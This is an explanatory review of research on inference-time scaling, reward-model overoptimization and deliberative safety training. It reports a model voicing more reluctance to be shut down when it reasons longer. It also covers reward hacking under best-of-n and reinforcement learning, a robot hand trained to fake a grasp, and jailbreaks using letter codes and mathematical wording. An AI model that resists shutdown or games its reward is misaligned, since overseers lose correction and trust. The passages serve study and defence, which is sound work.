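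In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks of different sizes, for different lengths of time, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Jones saved copies of each network at many points during training and rated the copies by having them play each other.

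Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's computation therefore won about two thirds of the time. Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven. Curves fitted to results on small boards accurately predicted those on larger ones.

Jones trained the networks with a tree search of 64 positions per move and, on the 9 × 9 board, also tested them with searches of 1 to 512 positions. Larger searches made the same network much stronger, and ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search. For example, if one network needs 450 positions per move to reach a certain rating, a network with ten times the training needs about 30, and one with a hundred times the training needs about 2. The gains from search in Hex were also smooth, although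 Millidge expected amortized systems to be more predictable.

Jones was surprised that training could replace search so easily. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play across all the positions that may arise. AlphaZero's training also distills its search into the network, so longer training can replace some search.

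This explanation applies to positions like those in training. Every network in the experiment played on the board size it had trained on, against networks trained the same way. The forecasts for larger boards are for new networks trained on those boards, so they don't predict how well a network trained on a 7 × 7 board would play on a 9 × 9 one. In an unfamiliar game or position, the exchange rate between training and search could be almost anything. Rings of stones rarely came up in KataGo's self-play, so ten times as much ordinary self-play might replace very little of the search it needs to save one from capture.

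The trade-off between training and inference computation is rougher for language models. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much inference computation to perform equally well. This ratio depends on the task. Larger models gain more from each token on harder and longer tasks, while smaller models gain more on easier ones.

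### Beyond the training budget

A system that improves with more inference computation may stop improving once it uses more than it did in training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) calls continued improvement past that point compute extrapolation. Suppose a language model wrote at most 100,000 tokens per task during reinforcement learning. It has some compute extrapolation if its answers are better with a million tokens than with 100,000, and none if the extra tokens don't help.

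Tillman's reference point is an amount of computation per task, $N$, chosen so that 99 percent of all training computation goes to tasks that each use $N$ or less. The longest task in training would be a poor reference point, because one unusual task could change it completely. Say a model trains on two million tasks of 100,000 tokens each and on one task of a billion tokens. The billion-token task accounts for only about half a percent of the total, so the model probably learned little from it, and $N$ stays at 100,000 tokens.

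Tillman describes extrapolation by its ceiling and its slope. The ceiling is the multiple of $N$ at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the gains beyond $N$ with the trend below it. If $f(C)$ is the curve fitted to scores below $N$, then the slope at a larger amount $C$ is the number $p$ for which

$$\text{score}(C)=f(N)+p\,\big[f(C)-f(N)\big]$$

Suppose the score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in tokens and reaches 50 at $N=100{,}000$. The trend predicts 70 at 10 million tokens. If the model actually scores 60, then

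$$p=\frac{60-50}{70-50}=0.5$$

If the score never rises above 60 after that, the ceiling is 100 times $N$.

To gain 20 points beyond $N$, a model with a slope of 1 needs 100 times as much computation, but one with a slope of 0.5 needs 10,000 times as much. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns about charts that hide such large increases. When each step along the horizontal axis is a tenfold increase in computation, a straight line means that steady gains require exponentially more computation.

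Tree search often continues to improve results to some extent when given more computation than in training. Jones's networks kept improving with searches up to eight times as large as those in training. MuZero's learned model remained effective in Go at about a hundred times the training budget, but its gains in Atari leveled off at about twice the training budget.

Tillman concludes that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 lacked compute extrapolation. Tillman thinks AI companies began to master it only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some domains. It is probably easier to achieve in fields like mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can detect small amounts of progress.

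Outsiders have trouble checking this history because companies don't publish how much computation they use per task in training. Without knowing $N$, for instance, we can't tell whether any of GPT-6 Astra's gain from longer reasoning on the ARC-AGI-3 games was extrapolation. MIRI reports that the largest useful token budget has grown over time. This fits Tillman's account, but the budget would also have grown if companies had trained newer models on longer tasks and so raised $N$.

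Tillman argues that compute extrapolation makes it much harder to test for dangerous capabilities, because a model that fails at a cyberattack on a budget of \$100 might succeed for someone who spends \$100,000. Without compute extrapolation, testers could be fairly sure that a larger budget than theirs wouldn't reveal more. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that newer models benefit disproportionately from additional computation, and warned that scores from tests on a restricted budget can lead decision-makers to underestimate what AI agents can do.

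AISI's finding is compatible with MIRI's finding that the gain per token shows no consistent trend over time. A newer model can gain more in total from a large budget without gaining more per token if it keeps improving for longer.

### Measuring ability when scores keep rising

Testers have often avoided choosing a budget by giving a model enough tokens for its score to level off. In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, published a note on what to report when scores don't level off. One option is the rate of return. If the score rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in spending, testers can report that number. If the score follows a power law, they can report the percentage increase in score for each 1 percent increase in spending.

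Another option is to compare agents with people on the same budget. METR defines the expenditure horizon as the largest amount at which the agent still does at least as well as people who spend the same. In symbols, with $s_A(x)$ and $s_H(x)$ for the agent's and the human's scores after spending $x$, it is

$$\sup\{x\ge 0:\ s_A(x)\ge s_H(x)\}$$

METR thinks that on most current tasks, agents improve quickly at first and then slow down, while people improve more steadily.

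| Spending | Agent's score | Human's score |
|---|---|---|
| \$100 | 50 | 30 |
| \$1,000 | 60 | 50 |
| \$10,000 | 70 | 70 |
| \$100,000 | 80 | 90 |

The agent's expenditure horizon is \$10,000. If a better agent scored 5 points more at every budget, the horizon would rise to about \$32,000. But the measure becomes unstable when the human and agent scores rise with budget at similar rates. If the human score rose by 11 points per tenfold increase in budget instead of 20, the same 5-point gain would multiply the horizon by 100,000. If the agent does better than people at every budget, the horizon has no finite value.

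The curve also depends on how testers measure it. They can record an agent's score at many points during one long run, or start a separate run for each budget. An agent that knows it has a week may spend the first day preparing, so it can score lower after that day than an agent told it has only a day. Scores recorded during one long run would then understate what an agent can achieve with a small budget.

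Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that spending on inference can rise because models take on larger tasks, not only because they use more computation on the same tasks. If running a model costs \$10 for a job that a person would do for \$100, and \$100 for a job that a person would do for \$1,000, spending has grown tenfold but is still 10% of the human cost. A forecast that treats this growth as necessary for better performance would overstate how much extra computation each task needs.

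### Success and trace length as problems grow

Performance can also change regularly with problem size. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which are smaller networks trained on R1's outputs, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. The models had to add up a list of numbers, check whether brackets were properly nested, decide whether a string contained an even or odd number of ones, or find the item at a given position in a list. Each task had 100 problems at each of 12 sizes, from 2 to 500 items.

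Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with the number of items, $n$:

$$p(n)=p_\infty+(p_0-p_\infty)\,e^{-n/\nu}$$

Here $p_0$ is the accuracy on the smallest possible problem, and $p_\infty$ is the accuracy that remains on very long ones, for instance from guessing. Accuracy falls more slowly when the decay scale $\nu$ is larger. On addition, $\nu$ was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest.

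If we take $p_0=1$ and $p_\infty=0$ for simplicity, the smallest model adds 50 numbers correctly about 15 percent of the time and almost never adds 200 correctly. The largest succeeds 87 percent of the time with 50 numbers, 58 percent with 200 and 25 percent with 500. Constant error rates per number of about 3.7 percent for the smallest model and 0.3 percent for the largest would produce the same curves.

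The decay scale also grew regularly with model size. On addition, doubling the number of weights multiplied it by about 1.6. But the uncertainty is large enough to matter for forecasts. The researchers' 95 percent interval implies that a model with ten times as many weights could have a decay scale anywhere from 3.4 to 7.1 times as large.

Other tests show a similar pattern, but the rates vary widely. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) reports that, for five models on three kinds of problem, the chance of still being on track is multiplied by a constant factor at each step. For a DeepSeek model, that factor was 0.955 on one kind of problem and 0.684 on another. At those rates, it would complete ten steps about 63 percent of the time on the first kind and 2 percent on the second. So even if we know that accuracy will fall exponentially on a new task, we may not know how fast until we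 test it.

The constant factor may not hold everywhere, either. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), reasoning models attempted rearrangement puzzles that an ordinary search program can solve in under a tenth of a second. The paper attributes the models' failures to an error rate that grows with each step, because a longer trace dilutes information about the current arrangement. Prompts that encouraged longer reasoning raised accuracy by less than 2 points.

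Laber and colleagues also found that the average length $\ell$ of the traces behind correct answers followed a power law, $\ell(n)=A\,n^{\alpha}$. When the task was to find an item in a list of $n$ items, $\alpha$ was between 0.52 and 0.57, so doubling the list made the trace about 45 percent longer. Larger models solved more problems but did not systematically use fewer tokens on the ones they solved. METR quotes a similar finding from McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, who attribute most of the gains across successive generations of models to solving more tasks more reliably, and less to efficiency.

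These averages leave out failed attempts, so they don't predict how much a model will write on a problem it can't solve. The five models also came from two base model families that divide text into tokens differently, which makes their traces harder to compare.

Newer models differ in how the length of their reasoning traces changes as problems get harder. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) measured trace length on logic problems that required increasingly deep chains of deduction. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two other models wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth, with modest growth. Kimi K2.6's traces were longest at a depth of around 16 and then got shorter, while Qwen3.5's kept growing. Estimating how many tokens a deep problem will take from shallow ones would therefore require a different curve for each model.

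### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Even when we can reliably predict a model's average score, we may not be able to predict its answer to a particular problem. Suppose two models each average 60 percent on the same ten yes-or-no questions. The first gets the same six right every time, while the second has a 60 percent chance of getting each question right on each trial. After a few trials, we can predict all of the first model's answers, but we can't reliably predict any of the second's.

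Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this difference by asking models the same questions repeatedly, usually at least 30 times each. They divided the error on each question into bias, which comes from the model's average answer being wrong, and variance, which comes from its answers differing from one another. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error due to variance:

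$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i\big(\text{bias}_i^2+\text{variance}_i\big)}$$

Under squared error, the first model in the example has a bias of 1 on the four questions it gets wrong and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second model has a squared bias of $0.4^2=0.16$ and a variance of $0.6\times0.4=0.24$ on every question, so its error-incoherence is $0.24/0.40=0.6$.

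The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on tasks that included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that led to longer reasoning. Hard questions might produce both long reasoning and inconsistent answers, so the researchers also compared repeated answers to the same question, splitting them at that question's median reasoning length. The answers with longer reasoning had substantially higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar in both groups.

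That comparison rules out question difficulty as the explanation, but it doesn't show that writing more makes answers inconsistent. A model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models larger reasoning budgets, accuracy rose, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A larger budget can make a model somewhat more consistent even though, within any one budget, its longest traces are the least consistent.

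Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed the same or rose, though the results were noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate single steps of an ordinary optimization program, then had them repeat the step at inference. Error-incoherence rose as the networks took more steps. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, which means that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

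Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, as theory predicts. For example, if the squared bias is 0.1 and the variance is 0.3, averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.03 and error-incoherence from 75 to 23 percent. But an agent can't average over attempts when its actions are irreversible, such as deleting a file or sending a payment.

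Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems are more likely to fail through accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. Critics have objected to this inference in particular. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) argues that the technical meaning of incoherence is easily confused with the ordinary one, and that no result from the experiments could have supported conclusions about future alignment. On a science question, for instance, bias means choosing the same wrong option every time, which a model can do without having a wrong goal if it has learned a false fact.

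*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* makes a different objection, that the results also fit a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with the particular models tested. According to *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. These objections mostly don't affect the narrower finding about repeated answers. If a model's errors on a question vary from run to run, we can't infer much about the next run from a single test.

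### Tasks where more reasoning lowers accuracy

In some tasks, even the direction of the effect is hard to predict. Gema, Hägele and colleagues built tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). One type of task is to count your fruits when you have an apple and an orange. The answer is always two, but the prompt also includes irrelevant statements about probabilities or pieces of program code.

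The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled tests, they told the model how much to reason. In the natural tests, they let the model decide, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. The table gives some of the results, in percent. The last two rows show how often the models' answers expressed no desire to avoid being shut down.

| Question | Model | Test | Little reasoning | Long reasoning |
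|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant probabilities | Claude Opus 4 | Controlled | Nearly 100 | 85 to 90 |
| Counting, with five irrelevant statements | DeepSeek R1 | Natural | 70 | 30 |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | Claude Opus 4 | Controlled | Nearly 100 | About 80 |
| Attitude to being shut down | Claude Sonnet 4 | Controlled | 60 | 47 |
| Attitude to being shut down | o3 | Controlled | 72 | 76 |

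R1's 40-point drop did not occur in the controlled version of the test. A model that chooses its own reasoning length may write more because it is already confused, a possibility that also applies to Hägele and colleagues' comparison of long and short traces. The drops for Opus 4 are better evidence that extra reasoning can itself hurt performance, because the researchers set its reasoning budgets. In the traces, models often considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details.

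Models also applied methods from training that didn't suit the question. In one example, they were told about a room where two people have a 50.7 percent chance of sharing a birthday, then asked how many rooms there are. Models recognized the birthday paradox and began to calculate probabilities, so the extra inference computation went into carrying out a memorized method. Adding more irrelevant statements tended to raise accuracy on these questions, most clearly for o3, probably because it made the paradox harder to recognize.

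In another task, models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, which were plausible but weaker predictors. Giving the model 8 or 16 examples of students with their real grades largely corrected this, because it could check its guesses against them.

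Gema and colleagues looked for tasks that would show this effect, so their results don't show how common it is. On standard arithmetic tests, models stayed highly accurate however long they reasoned. Results also differed between models on the same task. When the question included irrelevant code and the researchers controlled reasoning length, longer reasoning lowered Opus 4's accuracy but raised o3's.

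More ordinary tests suggest that smaller losses are common. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured how often six models would have been right if they had stopped reasoning at different points. By the end of their traces, accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below its peak. Some of that gap may be noise, because the highest of many uncertain estimates tends to be too high. Most later steps left accuracy unchanged. The amount of overthinking also varied between runs of the same model on the same question, so a fixed stopping point would cut some traces too early and others too late.

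*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates harmless extra text from reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks these changes of answer and finds that R1-32B kept benefiting from extra reasoning for longer than s1-32B, although both models have 32 billion parameters. A reasoning budget that suits one model may therefore be too large for another, even on the same questions.

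When asked about being shut down, Claude Sonnet 4 with no reasoning tended to deny having any preference about its survival. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it more often expressed reluctance to be turned off, though it also questioned whether the feeling was real. Sonnet 4 was the only model with a consistent decline on these questions, and answers to most other safety questions changed little or showed no clear trend. Gema and colleagues recommend testing models across the full range of reasoning lengths, since a test with only short reasoning would have missed Sonnet 4's change.

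## One reward model used two ways: choosing among samples or training on it

Longer reasoning lowers accuracy only on some tasks. Extra computation does harm more consistently when developers use it to raise the score from a reward model, a network trained to predict how highly people would rate an output. They can raise that score at inference or in training. If they use the same reward model and starting model in both cases, only the timing of the optimization differs.

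Best-of-n sampling is a simple kind of direct optimization at inference. The model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The weights stay the same, so the next prompt requires $n$ new answers. Reinforcement learning amortizes this optimization by using the reward model's scores in training. Afterwards, the model writes one answer per prompt without the reward model.

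### Why high scores stop meaning good answers

A reward model learns from pairs of answers where people have marked the better one. Most of these answers are ordinary, so its scores are most reliable on ordinary answers. Choosing or training for high scores favors unusual answers, including some that score well only because the reward model overrates them, much as KataGo's search chose moves that its value function overrated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

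Random errors alone would not make the answers worse. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with mean 0 and equal variance. An answer that scores 4 then has an average quality of 2, and one that scores 6 has an average quality of 3. The gap between score and quality widens, but quality still rises. Quality falls only if, among the highest-scoring answers, the average error grows faster than the score.

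Say a reward model ranks answers correctly except for its top 5 percent, which are worthless. Every other answer has a quality equal to its percentile, from 0 to 0.95. The average quality of the chosen answer is then

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,0.95^{\,n+1}$$

This is 0.45 for a single sample, peaks at 0.62 with four samples, and falls to 0.39 with 16 and 0.006 with 100. At least one of 100 samples is almost certain to be in the worthless group, and best-of-n will choose it.

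Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, average quality changes direction at most once as $n$ grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

### The experiment with a "gold" reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this decline. Human ratings were too expensive, so they replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion weights, which they called the gold model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of these. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and used the gold model to measure the answers' true quality.

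To measure how far optimization had moved the model, they used the KL divergence. For a starting model $\pi_0$ and an optimized model $\pi$, it is the average of $\ln\big(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)\big)$ over the answers $y$ that $\pi$ gives. Their distance $d$ is its square root. The gold scores followed two different curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\ln d)$$

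Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting model. In both curves, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. In the reinforcement learning curve, $\beta$ multiplies $\ln d$ instead of $d$, so the curve bends down more gently. At a given distance, reinforcement learning had usually produced less of both the improvement and the later damage. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so developers could optimize against them further before the gold score fell.

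The researchers chose the parabola after seeing results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still fit when they tested $n$ up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

These curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much more erratic. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes that scored −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was about potholes and scored 0.55. The gold model, which only stood in for human judgment, gave the pothole answer a higher score than "A sponge".

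### Equal distance, unequal computation

Anyone can calculate the distance for best-of-n without running an experiment. If no two answers have the same score, the chosen answer's percentile $u$ has density $nu^{n-1}$, compared with a density of 1 for a single sample. The divergence is therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives a KL of 1.84 for $n=16$ and 5.91 for $n=1{,}000$, or distances $d$ of 1.35 and 2.43. Drawing 62.5 times as many samples moves the model only 1.8 times as far. The formula gives an upper limit when answers repeat, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives tighter ones. For example, a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability can't exceed a KL of $\ln 2\approx0.69$, however many samples it draws.

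KL grows much faster with added computation in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n sampling. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning's KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the steps about quadrupled the KL. Quadrupling the KL of best-of-1,000 would take about 50 billion samples per prompt.

The gap can be large in practice. In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025), models wrote programs that draw pictures. Versions trained with more reinforcement learning beat an early checkpoint when both took the best of the same number of samples. Their lead shrank as the number of samples grew, and by extrapolation would disappear only at 1 million to 100 million samples.

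Two methods with the same KL can also carry different risks. An answer that the starting model writes with probability $q$ appears among $n$ samples with probability at most $nq$. If the starting model writes a harmful answer once in a million tries, best-of-16 can return it at most 16 times in a million, however badly the reward model overrates it. Another model with the same KL as best-of-16, 1.84, could give that answer about one time in six, because KL limits only the average change in log-probability.

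Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare optimization methods. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning initially needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher.

### How far the data allows

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how hard developers can push a reward model trained on a given number of comparisons, $M$. In their mathematical model, the true qualities of answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. They proved that no method, at training or at inference, can gain more than

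$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL from the starting model. The gain is limited by distance at first, then by data. If one answer in a thousand is relevant and there are 3,000 comparisons, the data becomes the tighter limit once best-of-n passes about 18 samples. With 300,000 comparisons, that happens at about 1,600 samples. The ceiling rises from 2.0 to only 3.6 standard deviations, despite the hundredfold increase in data.

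The experiment used a 70-billion-weight gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion weights, and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. As $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, though $\ln M$ fit about equally well for the smallest proxy. An idealized version of reinforcement learning gave similar results, but it only reweighted the 8,192 samples, whereas real training can lead a model to write answers that would never appear in a sample of that size.

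In theory, optimizing harder against the reward model eventually stops improving the answers but doesn't make them worse on average. This is because the reward model in the proof scores each answer by its expected quality given the data, so an answer the data gives no information about gets an average score. Real reward models can instead give very high scores to answers unlike any in their data.

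### Making best-of-n more cautious

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison model. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the bound is

$$\frac{C}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $C$ is larger when the starting model rarely writes answers as good as the comparison model's, and $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the starting model's answers. Drawing more samples raises the chance of getting a good answer, but also the chance of getting a badly overrated one. Suppose a reward model is perfect except that it overrates one in 10,000 of the starting model's answers by a full point. Its root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ is only 0.01, but 10,000 samples have a 63 percent chance of including at least one overrated answer.

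Huang and colleagues also proved that best-of-n can't always avoid this growing loss. Their alternative picks an answer at random, favoring high scores, but limits how many times likelier any answer can become than it was under the starting model. With a limit of 50, that one answer in 10,000 would come up at most 0.5 percent of the time, however many samples the system drew. The method's guarantee doesn't get worse as $n$ grows.

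How much best-of-n needs replacing depends on how success is measured. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) used the win rate, which is how often the chosen answer is truly better than one from the starting model. Best-of-n is optimal by that measure when $n$ is well chosen, but it can get worse when $n$ is too large, so they also designed a variant that provably doesn't.

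Another option is to penalize unfamiliar answers directly. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers to grade-school math problems (GSM8K). When the small network's prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike those it trained on, so the method subtracts a penalty from the answer's score. The table shows accuracy in percent for a 3-billion-weight Llama model, first at the best $n$ and then at $n=512$.

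| Test | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three tests, although the small network was trained only on GSM8K. But on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, the system did best when it chose the most typical answer without using the reward model. The reward model evidently scored answers poorly on those two tests, so the penalty might help less with a stronger reward model.

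Khalaf and colleagues instead calculate the best $n$ from true quality scores for a sample of answers, which might come from a slower and better judge. They also found that setting $n$ to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution closely approximates the result that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims for. This could let a developer estimate how strongly to optimize for the reward before training a model, although real training may not reach that ideal result.

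### Good for choosing, bad for training

A reward model can be useful for one method and useless for the other. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used 113 reward models to choose among 16 samples from one language model. Scores on the benchmark, which mostly requires picking the one right answer out of four, predicted the quality of these choices with a correlation of 0.87.

They then trained the same language model by reinforcement learning against 17 reward models. All the reasonably good reward models gave similar results if they suited the training, but performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model family than the language model or had been trained on different prompts. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced little or no improvement. One likely reason is that best-of-16 only chooses among answers the starting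 model already writes, while training can move the model toward answers on which a mismatched reward model is unreliable.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on their size. If a good answer scores 0.51 and a bad one 0.50, best-of-n picks the good one every time, but reinforcement learning gets only a weak signal to prefer it.

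### Limits, corrections and shared errors

Best-of-n is easier to bound, because the limit of $nq$ holds for any reward model and needs no experiment. But the limit is relative to the model that generates the samples, so if reinforcement learning has already made a bad answer common, choosing among 16 samples offers little protection. Reinforcement learning has no comparable built-in limit. Developers can add a KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

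Best-of-n is also easier to undo than training. A developer can go back to generating one sample, or replace the reward model, and the change takes effect with the next answer. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that trained models need retraining whenever preferences change. A developer who has kept the old weights can discard the reinforcement learning, but removing one unwanted behavior while keeping the other effects takes more training. Best-of-n loses this advantage if developers train the model to imitate the selected answers.

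Both methods will find answers that the reward model overrates, and a better reward model helps both. Developers can collect new comparisons of the optimized model's answers and train the next reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into $k$ equal stages, with a refreshed reward model for each, would add $\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\ln k$ to the final gold score, if the coefficients stay the same across stages and the stages' distances sum to $d$.

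New comparisons can't correct the raters' own errors. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If raters can't tell this from a real grasp, each new reward model will learn to score it highly, and both methods will favor it.

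## Following safety rules by reasoning about them

People can also write down what they want from a model instead of only rating its answers. For example, AI companies write rules about which requests their models should refuse. A developer can use these rules to pick good responses to many requests and train the model to give similar ones, or train the model to recall the rules and reason about how they apply before it answers.

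The choice matters most for requests unlike those in training. Many of these are jailbreaks, in which someone deliberately looks for inputs that training didn't cover to get the model to break its rules.

### Training a model to recall the rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), by Melody Guan and colleagues, introduced a way to train models to reason about safety rules. OpenAI blames many failures of earlier safety training on models having to respond immediately, even in difficult cases, and having to infer the rules from labeled examples without seeing their text.

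Deliberative alignment begins with a reasoning model that has learned to be helpful but has had no safety training. The researchers put the relevant rules in its input along with a request, and the model writes a reasoning trace that refers to the rules, then an answer. A reward model with access to the rules filters out poor examples. The researchers then delete the rules from the input and fine-tune the model on what remains. With $s$ for the rules, $x$ for the request, $c$ for the trace and $y$ for the answer, the two steps are

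$$(c,y)\sim p_\theta(c,y\mid s,x),\qquad \max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\phi(c,y\mid x)\big]$$

The old weights $\theta$ generate the examples with the rules in context. Training then teaches the new weights $\phi$ to produce the same text without the rules, so $\phi$ stores both the rules and a way of reasoning about them. This is a form of distillation in which the student learns the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers.

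A reward model that is given the rules then provides the scores for reinforcement learning. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, the researchers selected traces for quality only during fine-tuning. Scoring them in reinforcement learning could teach a model to write traces that look good, much as students do when a teacher grades their reflections on homework.

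In OpenAI's main example, a user asks in a simple letter code for a payment method that the police can't trace, with an instruction not to print the decoded text. In its reasoning trace, the model o1 decodes the request, identifies the trick, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses. A model trained only to refuse plainly worded requests might not recognize this one. Both the code and the rule probably appeared in o1's training, even if the combination was new.

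OpenAI reports that o1 resisted more jailbreaks than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time, while refusing fewer harmless requests. The second result matters because a model could resist every jailbreak by refusing everything. But o1 and GPT-4o differ in much more than their safety training. *LLMs之o3:《Deliberative Alignment》*, a Chinese commentary that reproduces the paper's introduction, reports experiments that varied the training itself. Fine-tuning on traces gave the model a strong starting tendency to reason about safety, and reinforcement learning then refined that reasoning.

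### Other languages, codes and attacks

OpenAI also says that deliberative alignment generalizes strongly to out-of-distribution safety scenarios, but its announcement gives no figures for this. An outside test, *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024), found o1 safer overall but still vulnerable, especially to harmful requests written as mathematics. A model may recognize a harmful request in a simple letter code but still treat a mathematical version of it as an ordinary exercise.

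Fine-tuning a model on a reasoning model's refusals, but not the reasoning behind them, can make the model less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* when they fine-tuned three open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, hoping to protect the models against jailbreaks in many languages. The result doesn't show that training on the reasoning too would have worked.

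*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) makes a more direct comparison. It analyzes why refusal training often fails against unfamiliar attacks and finds that training models to reason with guidelines generalizes better. This method still did worse than the best existing safety training on some unfamiliar attacks. Adding more relevant guidelines made one kind of attack succeed less often, and choosing the best of several answers also helped substantially.

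The two kinds of training also have different effects inside a network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared them in three open models with 8 or 9 billion weights and found that the way a model computes a refusal depends on the training method as well as the safety data.

### Covert actions

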